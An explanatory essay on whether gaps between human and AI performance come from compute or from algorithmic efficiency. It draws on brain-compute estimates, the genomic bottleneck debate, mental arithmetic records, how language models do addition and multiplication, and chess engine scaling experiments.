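# Why humans and AI systems perform differently across tasks: compute or algorithmic efficiency

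## The question and the quantities it needs

Humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ widely in which tasks they do well. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but nearly everyone can draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s, as Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, but algorithms that pick objects out of pictures did not match people until the 2010s.

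Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning is easy to build into a machine while perception and movement are hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec described it in 1988. He attributed it to evolution, which has had longer to improve older skills, but the observation doesn't depend on that explanation. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) restates the paradox for current systems, which pass medical licensing exams and write software, while the most capable robot in a typical household is a vacuum cleaner.

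If the paradox is right, human effort is a poor gauge of how much work a task takes. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives chess as an example, arguing that playing far better than people do is not computationally difficult and that people are simply bad at it. Explaining the performance gaps requires a measure of work that applies to both brains and machines.

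### Two explanations and two rivals

"Compute" is shorthand for the operations that a brain or a machine performs, usually counted as arithmetic operations. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) counts each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

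A performance gap between humans and AI systems might arise because one side uses more compute, or because one side has greater algorithmic efficiency, meaning it needs less compute to reach a given performance. Giving both sides the same number of operations would distinguish these explanations, though nobody can run this experiment directly on a brain. The gap would close if it came from compute alone and remain if it came from efficiency. If it closed partway, the question would be how much each factor contributed.

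Besides compute and algorithmic efficiency, data could explain a difference in performance. A system may do better because it has had more experience, or because it has better data efficiency, meaning it needs less experience to reach a given performance. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) notes that developers trained one system for answering questions about images on more than ten million labelled examples, and that a child would have to ask a question every second of her early life to receive as many.

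Priors are what a learner already assumes or knows about the world before it starts the task. Zador notes that a colt walks within hours of birth and a spider can hunt from the start. Neither has had time to learn much. A learner with a strong prior looks data-efficient because it needs few examples, but its advantage comes from what it started with, and its way of learning may be ordinary.

Erdil wrote his essay at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch sorts performance differences under compute, data and algorithms. This scheme has no separate category for priors, so they fall under algorithms by default, which causes some of the problems with Erdil's argument.

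Running compute is what a brain or machine uses to perform a task once, and learning compute is what it uses to acquire the ability, over a training run or a lifetime. The image classifier ResNet-152, for example, uses about ten billion FLOP on a single picture and took about a billion times as many to train, according to figures in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith's summary of his work for that grant-making organisation. Comparing a machine's training run with a person's afternoon spent on a task therefore mixes learning compute with running compute. Heavy training can also produce a network that needs little compute to run, so a network with low running compute may have required a lot of learning compute.

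### Hardware and software as substitutes

Many older forecasts of human-level AI consisted roughly of estimating the brain's computation, finding the year in which that much hardware becomes cheap, and adding some time for writing the software. Writing for AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, Katja Grace objects in *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) that this approach treats hardware and software as separate thresholds, when in practice a programmer can often make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

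Her example is the board game Go. MoGo, a sophisticated program, reached a certain rating with enough hardware for 64 simulated games. FatMan, a weaker program, needed enough hardware for 1,024 to reach the same rating. The hardware gap is probably smaller than sixteen-fold, since each of FatMan's simulations likely takes less computation. If one plots hardware on one axis and software quality on the other, both programs lie on a single line of equal performance, which economists call an indifference curve. Human-level performance at any task would have its own curve. The brain would be one point on it, and there is no particular reason to expect engineers to arrive at that same point.

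The answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If a large advance in software saves only a little hardware, nearly every design that matches people needs about as much compute as the brain, and compute explains most gaps. If a modest advance in software saves a lot of hardware, efficiency explains most of them. Grace knew of no strong evidence for either shape and had seen partial data only for chess and Go.

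AI Impacts' *Research topic*, an agenda for studying hardware, software and AI, finds the model plausible but lists five ways it could fail. "Hardware" and "software" may not be measurable enough for a given level of each to produce a stable level of performance. Performance may depend heavily on other things, such as training data or the peculiarities of one program. Different problems, and different ways of scoring them, may behave differently. The curves may exist but be too irregular to reason with. Finally, the region of hardware and software combinations that technical progress makes feasible may have a complicated shape, whereas the model assumes a neatly growing rectangle.

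Drawing a separate curve for each task deals with the variation between problems. Dependence on data is a more serious problem because it adds a third axis that the picture leaves out. Nobody has a unit for software, but one can measure it by how much hardware it saves. The agenda's proposed experiments point to this method, since they include running modern methods on 1980s hardware and 1980s methods on modern hardware. If a small modern chess program beats an old one on similar hardware, the difference is roughly the improvement in software.

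### Matching compute and the efficiency ratio

For a given task and a stated level of human performance, the *matching compute* is the least compute with which the best known program equals that performance. The *efficiency ratio* is the brain's estimated compute on the task divided by the matching compute, so a ratio above 1 means the machine is more efficient than the brain. Both definitions work for either running compute or learning compute, as long as each ratio uses the same kind for the brain and the machine.

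An invented example shows how the quantities behave. (In what follows 1e15 means 10 to the power 15, and so on.) Imagine a puzzle with scores from 0 to 100. A good amateur works on it for 100 seconds and scores 70. Put the brain at 1e15 FLOP/s, and the amateur has spent 1e17 FLOP. The best program, run with various budgets, does this:

| Compute per puzzle (FLOP) | Program's score |
|---|---|
| 1e10 | 50 |
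| 1e11 | 60 |
| 1e12 | 70 |
| 1e13 | 78 |
| 1e14 | 84 |

The program reaches 70 at 1e12 FLOP, the matching compute, so the efficiency ratio is 1e17 divided by 1e12, or 100,000. If we replace the amateur with a champion who scores 84 in the same time, the matching compute rises to 1e14 and the ratio falls to 1,000, even though the program hasn't changed. A ratio therefore means little unless we specify whose performance it refers to.

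Suppose further that the program's owners run it at 1e14 FLOP, so that it beats the amateur by 84 to 70. How much of that win is compute and how much efficiency? Write C for the compute the machine actually uses, B for the brain's and M for the matching compute. Then

C/M = (C/B) × (B/M).

The left side is the machine's surplus, the factor by which its compute exceeds what it needed for a draw. Here it is 100. The first factor on the right is the machine's compute advantage over the brain, 1/1,000, and the second is the efficiency ratio, 100,000. The machine wins with a thousandth of the brain's compute, so efficiency more than accounts for the win. If the matching compute had been 1e17 and the machine had run at 1e19, the surplus would still be 100, but compute would account for all of it.

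On some tasks, no program has matched people with any amount of compute tried so far. If the best program still scored 60 at 1e20 FLOP, the matching compute would be above 1e20 FLOP and the ratio below 1/1,000, but we would not know how far below. On any task, a better program would lower the matching compute, so known ratios can only understate what machines could do.

A human and a machine can also get the same score while doing different tasks. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) warns that even with careful benchmarks, it is not obvious that humans and computers are solving the same problem. A machine that receives the puzzle as a list of symbols skips the visual processing a person does to read it.

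### How much computation a brain does

Every ratio has a figure for the brain in its numerator, and the evidence for that figure is poor. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He gives most weight to the one that estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Nerve cells, or neurons, send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes across junctions called synapses. The brain has about 1e11 neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, then 1e13 to 1e15 spikes cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each, which gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. His separate estimate for modeling whether each neuron fires gives the same range. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and sees less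 than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed.

In a shorter calculation, Erdil multiplies 1e14 synapses by 1 to 100 firings per second, counts each firing as about one multiply-and-add, and gets 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s. This is well within Carlsmith's range, but partly by luck, because Erdil's firing rates are ten to a hundred times higher than Carlsmith's and his compute allowance per spike is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. With Carlsmith's firing rates and Erdil's allowance, the result would be only 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. The lower rates look better supported: Carlsmith thinks many published estimates assume too much firing, and *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of brains and chips, uses about one synaptic operation every two seconds. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also argues for modest downward adjustments to Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate.

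To estimate the compute used in human learning, Erdil multiplies the brain's estimated FLOP per second by a billion seconds, roughly the first thirty years of life, and gets 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP. Carlsmith's wider range for the brain would give 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

None of these numbers is a count of operations that the brain performs. A spike is an all-or-nothing event whose effect depends on the strength of the synapse, which resembles multiplying by a weight. But a synapse also stores information and changes with experience, its timing may matter, and no one has established how much of this detail a model must include. Carlsmith says his estimates do not assume that the brain does anything like a FLOP. He asks how much compute would be enough to do the brain's tasks, and compares this to asking how many bricks would do the same job as a steel bridge. Some number of bricks would suffice, but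 the number "equivalent" to the steel is not well defined, and the smallest number that would do is unknown. People also cannot apply the brain's compute at will to a task such as the ten-digit multiplication.

Carlsmith also estimates the brain's compute from machine vision. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into categories, uses about 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need about 1e10 FLOP/s to keep pace. Carlsmith adjusts this figure for the network's shortcomings and divides it by the fraction of the brain that does this job. His high-end assumptions give 3e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is a fair cross-check for his purposes, but it can't be used in an efficiency ratio, because it assumes how much compute a machine would need for the same work and the ratio would only restate that assumption.

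So we have to use the mechanistic range, which makes every ratio uncertain by four orders of magnitude. In the invented example, the amateur's ratio of 100,000 could be anywhere from 1,000 to ten million. The machine is more efficient across that whole range, so the conclusion holds. A ratio of 10 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000, which wouldn't show whether the human or the machine is more efficient. Comparisons between tasks are more reliable because the same brain figure appears in every numerator. If it is 50 times too high, every ratio is 50 times too high, and the tasks still compare in the same way.

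FLOP/s also leaves out memory. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a single graphics processor (GPU) from 2021 could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. Two systems with equal compute may therefore differ greatly in what they can run. Carlsmith assumes that memory is always adequate, which is reasonable for his question but less safe for explaining why humans or AI systems do worse at a task.

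### Erdil's general argument

Erdil uses such estimates to argue that the brain must have key algorithmic advantages, an answer meant to cover all tasks. He says that frontier AI systems match or exceed the brain in compute, both for training and for running, and use much more data. In his view, only compute, data and algorithms could make the difference, so if the brain's algorithms were only as efficient as those of AI systems, we would already have superhuman AI. Writing in December 2024, he assumed we did not.

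The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The premise about compute is easy to accept if a lifetime of human learning takes 1e23 FLOP, but someone who estimates 1e26 can still attribute the failings of any system trained on less to a lack of compute. The premise about data is clearly right for text, but much less clearly so for sight and touch. Zador observes that although a child sees few labelled images, her total sensory input in the first months is large, and there is no agreed way to compare hours of seeing and handling things with a collection of documents.

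Erdil also compares whole brains with whole systems, but no single task uses the whole brain. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, holds about 80% of the neurons. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1 to 10%, and only part of that can be involved in naming what is in a picture. Carlsmith tries shares from 1% of the primary visual cortex to 10% of the whole visual cortex and calls the numbers "very made-up". On these numbers, recognising an image uses between 0.003% and 1% of the brain. If the whole brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, that is 3e10 to 1e13 FLOP/s.

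Counting only the share of the brain used for a task strengthens Erdil's conclusion where people outperform machines, because it means the brain needs even less compute. Where machines outperform people, it shrinks their apparent efficiency advantage, because most of the brain's computation was never directed at the task. The share varies from task to task, so ignoring it causes an error that, unlike an error in the whole-brain figure, does not cancel when one compares tasks. Learning raises the same problem. Ten thousand hours of practice is 3.6e7 seconds, under 4% of the billion seconds Erdil uses, and comes to between 4e21 and 4e23 FLOP at his rates. That figure is too low, because a person who takes up a skill at twenty draws on everything learnt before, but the figure for a whole lifetime is too high. Large language models pose a similar problem, because one training run produces thousands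 of abilities.

Erdil argues that the brain is better on average, not at everything. He says that it runs many algorithms, some of them inferior to their artificial counterparts, and gives the example of language models that read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy. The average changes as AI systems improve. On any particular task, either the brain or the AI system may have the advantage, and its size has to be measured on that task.

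### Whether evolution counts as training

A common reply to Erdil is that the brain has had more training than he counts. If hundreds of millions of years of evolution count as training, the brain's learning compute and data far exceed those of any machine, and its algorithms need not be special.

Erdil answers with the genome bottleneck argument. The brain has about 1e14 synapses, and at one byte each their strengths would fill 100 terabytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which he puts at 400 megabytes. (At two bits per base pair it would be about 750 megabytes, and *Lost in translation* gives the equivalent 6e9 bits, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The genome is far too small to store the strengths of the synapses, which correspond to the weights of an artificial network. Evolution can only have specified broader things, such as the brain's architecture,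 its learning rules and some basic instincts. Erdil concludes that evolution resembles the design of a network and its training method, and that the training itself happens within a lifetime.

Other estimates of the mismatch vary but are all large. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put it at five to six orders of magnitude for the human cortex, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts it at six or more for the brain. Not all animals have this mismatch. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could store the complete wiring of its 302 neurons about two thousand times over.

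The argument rules out a genome that lists the weights one by one, but not one that holds a compressed version of them. Zador, who coined the phrase "genomic bottleneck", thinks the genome does hold a compressed version. In his view, most animal behaviour is innate, and the genome carries it as rules for wiring, from which development builds a highly structured brain. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. *The Genomic Code* (2024) explicitly treats evolution as training, because a new animal inherits a compressed model that evolution has already fitted, whereas a new artificial network starts from random weights.

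Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether such compression can work. They trained a network of about 600,000 weights to read handwritten digits, along with a much smaller network, the "genome", that generated the large network's weights. With a genome 322 times smaller than the large network, the large network read 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. At 1,038-fold compression, it read 79% correctly. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, accuracy was 76% at 92-fold compression, compared with 89% after full training.

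A small genome can encode considerable skill, but the human cortex would need compression of a hundred thousand to a million times, and nobody has shown that performance survives compression near that level. The inherited start also helped later learning less than one might expect. On the photographs, the networks began with higher performance and then improved much as ordinary networks do from that level. A start fitted to digits did not help with pictures of clothing and slightly slowed learning. Transfer from the photographs to images of house numbers did work when the experimenters passed on only the early layers. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) gives a more optimistic account, in which selection on the brain's initial state provides both reflexes and a greater potential to learn. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic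 Bottleneck* (2026) describes learning as split between evolution and the individual lifetime, which fits the evidence better than either extreme.

A sensible comparison excludes evolution's computation from human learning compute and treats whatever the genome passes on as a prior. The same rule must then apply to machines. The research that produced a network's architecture is excluded from its training compute, and the architecture counts as part of what the network starts with. Pre-training on text counts as learning because it sets the weights directly.

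By this reasoning, Erdil is right to compare a training run to a human lifetime. But his further conclusion that the brain has better algorithms is ambiguous, because the brain's advantage might come from a better way of learning or from a better starting point, and his argument doesn't show which. The choice of tasks can help separate the two. Evolution has had ample time to build seeing and moving into the starting point, but no time to prepare anyone for long multiplication, so a human advantage at some equally recent skill would be harder to attribute to an inherited start.

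## Mental arithmetic

Long multiplication is the clearest case of a brain with ample compute getting very little out of it.

### What a multiplication costs

Suppose a person multiplies two eight-digit numbers in her head in one minute. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the middle of the estimates for the brain, her brain performs 6e16 FLOP. The school method takes a few hundred single-digit operations, since it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, then adds the 64 products in columns and carries. A modern processor needs one instruction, because the answer has at most sixteen digits and fits in the 64 bits the processor handles at once.

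If the machine needs one instruction to match a person, the efficiency ratio is about 6e16. This overstates the machine's advantage, because its multiplying circuit does several thousand one-bit operations within that instruction. If each of those operations is counted, the ratio is still about 1e13, and also using the lowest estimate of the brain's compute reduces it to about 1e11.

Only part of the brain works on the problem, so the ratio doesn't mean that the brain uses 6e16 operations to multiply. If that part is a thousandth of the brain, the ratio falls by a factor of a thousand but is still far above 1.

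A person who follows the school method takes much the same steps as a simple program, so the ratio doesn't show that people use a bad method. The waste is inside each step. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)* reports that Aaryan Shukla solved ten such problems in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds in December 2024, or about 15.5 seconds each. If he formed the 64 digit products in each problem one after another, he had about a quarter of a second for each product. At 1e15 FLOP/s, that is about 2.4e14 FLOP for a product like 7 × 8 = 56, so a shortage of compute isn't what makes people bad at multiplication.

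### A calculator built inside a game

Scott Alexander offers a possible explanation in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game in which players build things from blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks. Although the computer is fast, her calculator manages only a couple of operations per second, because the computer uses its processing power to simulate the blocks. Alexander suggests that brains may be so specialized for things like swinging through trees that they have to emulate a calculator in a similar way.

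A gaming computer performs about 1e13 operations per second, so a calculator built from blocks in a game uses trillions of the computer's operations for each operation of its own. The brain loses compute in roughly the same way, using 2.4e14 FLOP to multiply two digits.

Alexander adds that everybody must have the capacity to multiply ten-digit numbers, and calculation prodigies are better at accessing it. If he is right, people with similar brains should differ greatly at arithmetic, and practice should make a large difference. He has a doubt, though, because driving ought to use the brain's native abilities and yet people seem to vary widely at that too. This is a problem for the theory as a general explanation of why people differ so much, but not for its explanation of arithmetic.

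### Prodigies, records and the abacus

The 1845 note *Organ of Calculation* described an eight-year-old Vermont boy named Safford who could multiply two five-digit numbers in his head. That had also been the limit of Zerah Colburn, an earlier prodigy. Live Science's *14-year-old known as 'the human calculator' breaks 6 math world records* reports that Shukla, at 14, solved ten problems of that size in 51.69 seconds.

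The eight-digit record has fallen quickly as well:

| Year | Record-holder | Ten products | Each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Alberto Coto | 8 min 25 s | 50.5 s |
| 2018 | Marc Jornet Sanz | 2 min 49.85 s | 17.0 s |
| 2024 | Aaryan Shukla | 2 min 35.41 s | 15.5 s |

The first two times come from Art of Memory's *Mental Calculation World Cup* and World Mental Calculation's *Marc Jornet Sanz interview* (2018). One minute per problem, the pace in the example above, was therefore close to the world record in 2008. Brains did not change in sixteen years, so the threefold improvement must come from better methods, more practice or a larger pool of competitors, though we can't tell from the records how much each contributed.

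Colburn's later life suggests that the ability to do mental arithmetic can vary within one brain. According to *Organ of Calculation*, he lost it suddenly and could not regain it despite trying, though he presumably still had about as many neurons as before. This is only an anecdote, but a loss of access would explain the change better than a loss of compute.

Abacus training offers better evidence. An abacus represents numbers by the positions of beads on rods, and experienced users can calculate without one by picturing the beads. *Abacus in the Brain* reports that experts often handle numbers of more than ten digits this way, relying on visual imagery instead of language. This fits Alexander's theory well, because these experts are calculating with the visual system, which did evolve. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans*, a review, cites an early study by Stigler and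 colleagues which found that the skill comes mainly from practice rather than general ability, social background or earlier knowledge of mathematics.

People who choose to practise for years may have been talented to begin with, so random assignment matters. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2015), in *Abacus Training Affects Math and Task Switching Abilities*, randomly assigned seventy 7-year-olds to two hours of abacus training a week or to none. They tested the children after one year and three years, and reported effects on mathematics and switching between tasks. *Structural changes in left fusiform areas and associated fiber connections in children* compares 19 children who had trained for three to four hours a week with 19 who had not. After more than three years and roughly 500 hours of practice, the groups differed in the left fusiform area, which is part of the visual system.

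Neither experiment produced champions, and talent probably matters more at that level. *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition* describes a calculation expert known as G.M. who had competed for more than 25 years and held several world records. His estimated IQ was above 160, so his results can't show how far practice alone would take anyone else.

Memory is another possible bottleneck. Multiplying eight-digit numbers mentally requires keeping track of column sums, carries and the digits already found, and most people lose them long before the end. With pencil and paper, most adults could solve the same problem slowly, because they could write these down. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* describes a theory that calculation experts have a larger working memory for material in their own field. On this view, much of the gap between a champion and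 an ordinary adult comes from memory capacity, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

The evidence supports Alexander's claim that access to the brain's power varies and improves with practice, but not the stronger idea that a prodigy uses a large share of that power. At 15.5 seconds per problem, Shukla's brain still uses about 1.6e16 FLOP to do what a processor does in one instruction. Speeding up from one minute per problem to 15.5 seconds narrows the gap by only a factor of four, and the gap is more than ten orders of magnitude.

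### How language models add

Large language models waste compute on arithmetic in much the same way. They read and write text in chunks called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or groups of digits, and perform about two operations per parameter for each token. A model with eight billion parameters therefore performs about 16 billion operations per token, although the hardware it runs on could do the sum in a single operation.

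Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how three models with six to eight billion parameters add two numbers below 100. The models represent each number as a position on a line and as an angle on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line and circles together form a kind of helix. To add 27 and 45, a model in effect adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle that repeats every 10, seven tenths of a turn plus five tenths passes the top and stops at two tenths, so the last digit is 2. On the circle that repeats every 100, the hand stops at 72.

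In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, early layers carry the two numbers to the position where the answer will appear, middle layers combine them and later layers read off the sum. To check that the model uses the helix, the researchers replaced its internal state with a helix fitted to it, which largely restored the right answer. The method does not always give the right answer. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums right and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. The helix accounts less well for some other operations, including multiplying by 1.5.

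### Why they fail to learn multiplication

Multiplication is harder to learn because each digit of the answer depends on many pairs of digits. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two numbers *a* and *b*. For column *k*, add up the products that belong there and the carry from the column before:

total(k) = (sum of a(i) × b(j) for all i + j = k) + carry(k − 1).

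The answer's digit at position k is the remainder when total(k) is divided by 10, and the new carry is the whole number of tens. For 12 × 34, the totals are 8, then 6 + 4 = 10, then 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to multiply four-digit numbers. A two-layer network trained only on problems and answers got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole answers. It learned the digits at the two ends, which are easier, but stopped improving on the middle ones. A twelve-layer network did no better.

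Two changes to the training each fixed this. In the first, the researchers started with examples that included the worked steps, then removed a few more tokens of the working each round until only the problem and answer remained. The same two-layer design then reached 100%. In the second, they kept the plain examples but also trained the network to predict total(k) at each digit, and it reached 99%.

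The networks that failed and those that succeeded used practically the same compute to run, so compute can't explain the difference. A better way of learning explains only part of it, because both fixes also supplied information about the method, much as a teacher does by showing the working. Size can also help. Bai and colleagues cite other work in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95% after training on the task, though a much smaller two-layer network can do better.

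Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, went further by changing how the network receives the problem. He placed the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid, so that every later step involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule in 15 seconds from numbers of two to six bits, then made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Five other networks, including transformers, also learned the single step perfectly from the same grid, but failed on longer numbers because they could not repeat it stably. Wei argues that the transformers failed because the weight they give each cell depends on the size of the grid, so what they learned on small grids didn't work on larger ones. By choosing the layout and showing the 321-parameter network the correct next step, Wei gave it a strong prior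 that saved an enormous amount of compute.

Developers can't always add such fixes later. In the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) finds that changes that help networks trained from scratch often don't carry over to large models that have already been trained. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) also trained small language models from scratch, giving them each number as a single token made of its binary digits. The models learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

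### Performance with and without a calculator

How well a language model multiplies without tools depends on whether it is allowed to write out its working. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, made GPT-5.2 answer directly. It got every product right for numbers up to 126, but answered 127 × 82 with 10,314 instead of 10,414. Sato also tested the Qwen2.5 family, where more compute per answer helped, but not by much. The smallest model failed at 1 × 1, and the largest, with 144 times as many parameters, made its first error with numbers just above 42.

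Working step by step helps far more, but it takes a lot of computation. Kreitner and colleagues found that leading models of 2025 needed 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single hard calculation on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. They told the models not to use calculators but couldn't rule out that the proprietary ones did, so they treat the proprietary models' scores as upper bounds.

More recent models do better. In June 2026, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check, found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved all seven multiplication problems, the largest nine digits by nine, on each of five attempts. No model had solved the hardest problem in May 2025, but its answer key was wrong at the time because the software had rounded the product. That problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is also so conspicuous that its answer may well appear in training text.

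A calculator removes most of the difficulty of arithmetic. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 or earlier on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits each. Accuracy fell well below 100% on long numbers for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result wrongly. Without the tool, most of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were ones that schoolchildren make, such as misaligning the two numbers or forgetting to carry.

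Rough costs for one eight-digit multiplication look like this:

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Processor | 1 instruction |
| Long multiplication, digit by digit | a few hundred |
| Wei's 321-parameter network | 3e7 |
| Language model writing out its working | 1e15 to 6e15 |
| Record-holder's brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | 1.6e16 |

The figure for Wei's network follows from its size and the number of steps it takes. The figure for language models assumes 100 billion active parameters and uses Kreitner and colleagues' token counts, which come from somewhat harder problems. Either of the last two rows could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Even so, both general-purpose systems are many orders of magnitude less efficient than a small network built for the task.

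### Whether arithmetic is a special case

Ordinary adults' poor performance at multiplication may reveal little about other tasks, because evolution never selected anyone for multiplying and few people train for it. This argument is less convincing for champions, who have trained for years and still spend about 1e16 FLOP on a problem. Lack of practice also can't explain why Bai and colleagues' networks failed, since they were trained only on multiplication.

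The objection that evolution did not select for arithmetic is harder to dismiss. Arithmetic shows how much compute the brain can waste on a task it did not evolve to do, but not how much it wastes on seeing or walking. It does show that the brain's total compute is a poor guide to how much a machine needs. Computers overtook people at multiplication more than sixty years before the first supercomputer reached 1e15 FLOP/s in 2008.

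## Chess and Go

In chess, researchers can run the kind of experiment AI Impacts proposed for separating the effects of hardware and software, because many old programs still run and new programs can run on machines slowed to the speed of old hardware. Go allows a rougher version of the same test.

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is

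1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a lead of 100 points is expected to score 64% against their opponent, counting a draw as half a win. A 200-point lead raises this to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in May 2014. In April 2026, the chess programs (engines) Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero were rated 3652 and 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Engines and people are rated against separate pools of opponents, so the gap between their ratings is only approximate.

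### Search and evaluation

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) describes two kinds of work that a chess program does. The program looks ahead through the tree of possible moves and replies, and it evaluates the positions it reaches by estimating how likely each is to lead to a win. With ten possible moves per turn, looking four turns ahead produces 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead produces a million. Go branches much faster than chess. After one move by each player, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has more than 130,000.

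Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Stockfish both work backwards through the tree, assuming that each side will pick its best move. Engines of this type usually save time by dropping a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move they have already examined. Better evaluation also saves time, because a program that correctly evaluates a position as lost doesn't need to play it out. For decades programmers wrote the evaluation rules by hand. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, instead uses a neural network that learned by playing against itself. The network estimates who is winning and which moves are promising, and the search concentrates on those moves.

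Programs differ greatly in how they divide their effort between the two. IBM's paper *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed as 200 million positions per second, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists the speeds of AlphaZero and Stockfish. Tournament players average about three minutes per move, according to the 1997 article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*.

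| Player | Positions per second | Positions in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 200 million | 3.6e10 |
| Stockfish (2017) | 70 million | 1.3e10 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 80,000 | 1.4e7 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 16,000 | 2.9e6 |
| Grandmaster | about 0.5 | about 100 |

The figure for grandmasters comes from the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked players to think aloud and found that even grandmasters seldom considered more than 100 continuations. It may be too low for difficult positions. When Campitelli and Gobet gave players very complex positions, the stronger players searched faster, deeper and more widely, and some totals were about ten times higher than in earlier studies. Thinking aloud also misses anything a player does unconsciously.

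A grandmaster who examines 1,000 positions per move still examines less than a ten-thousandth as many as AlphaZero. AlphaZero, in turn, beat Stockfish while examining less than an eight-hundredth as many positions as Stockfish did. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, it performs 1.8e17 FLOP in three minutes, or about 1.8e15 FLOP per position if the grandmaster examines 100 positions. Stockfish, by comparison, spends roughly 3,000 processor cycles on each position.

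People can't simply choose to search as an engine does, because the brain is very inefficient when it follows a program step by step, as it is with long multiplication. Alan Turing wrote a chess algorithm that looked only two moves ahead. No computer of the time could run it, so he worked through it by hand. Each move took him 15 to 30 minutes, which is about 1e18 FLOP for the brain. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a computer from 2017 would need less than five milliseconds.

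### A modern engine on old hardware

In Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Stockfish 8 played about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older engines. Hippke converted the slower speeds into the speeds of old computers and found that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 on an ordinary 486 desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 specialised chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

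Hippke published a more careful version in 2021, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He started Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million positions per move, where it had a known rating on a public list, and had it play a copy of itself with half the time. He then repeated the match at lower and lower speeds and added up the rating differences. The table below summarizes his results.

| Positions per move | Rating | Average loss per halving since the row above |
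|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 24 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 76 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 179 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 268 |

Using benchmarks from real computers, he moved the date at which Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1994 to 1997. The engines of the time did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006. Better software was therefore equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute by his earlier estimate.

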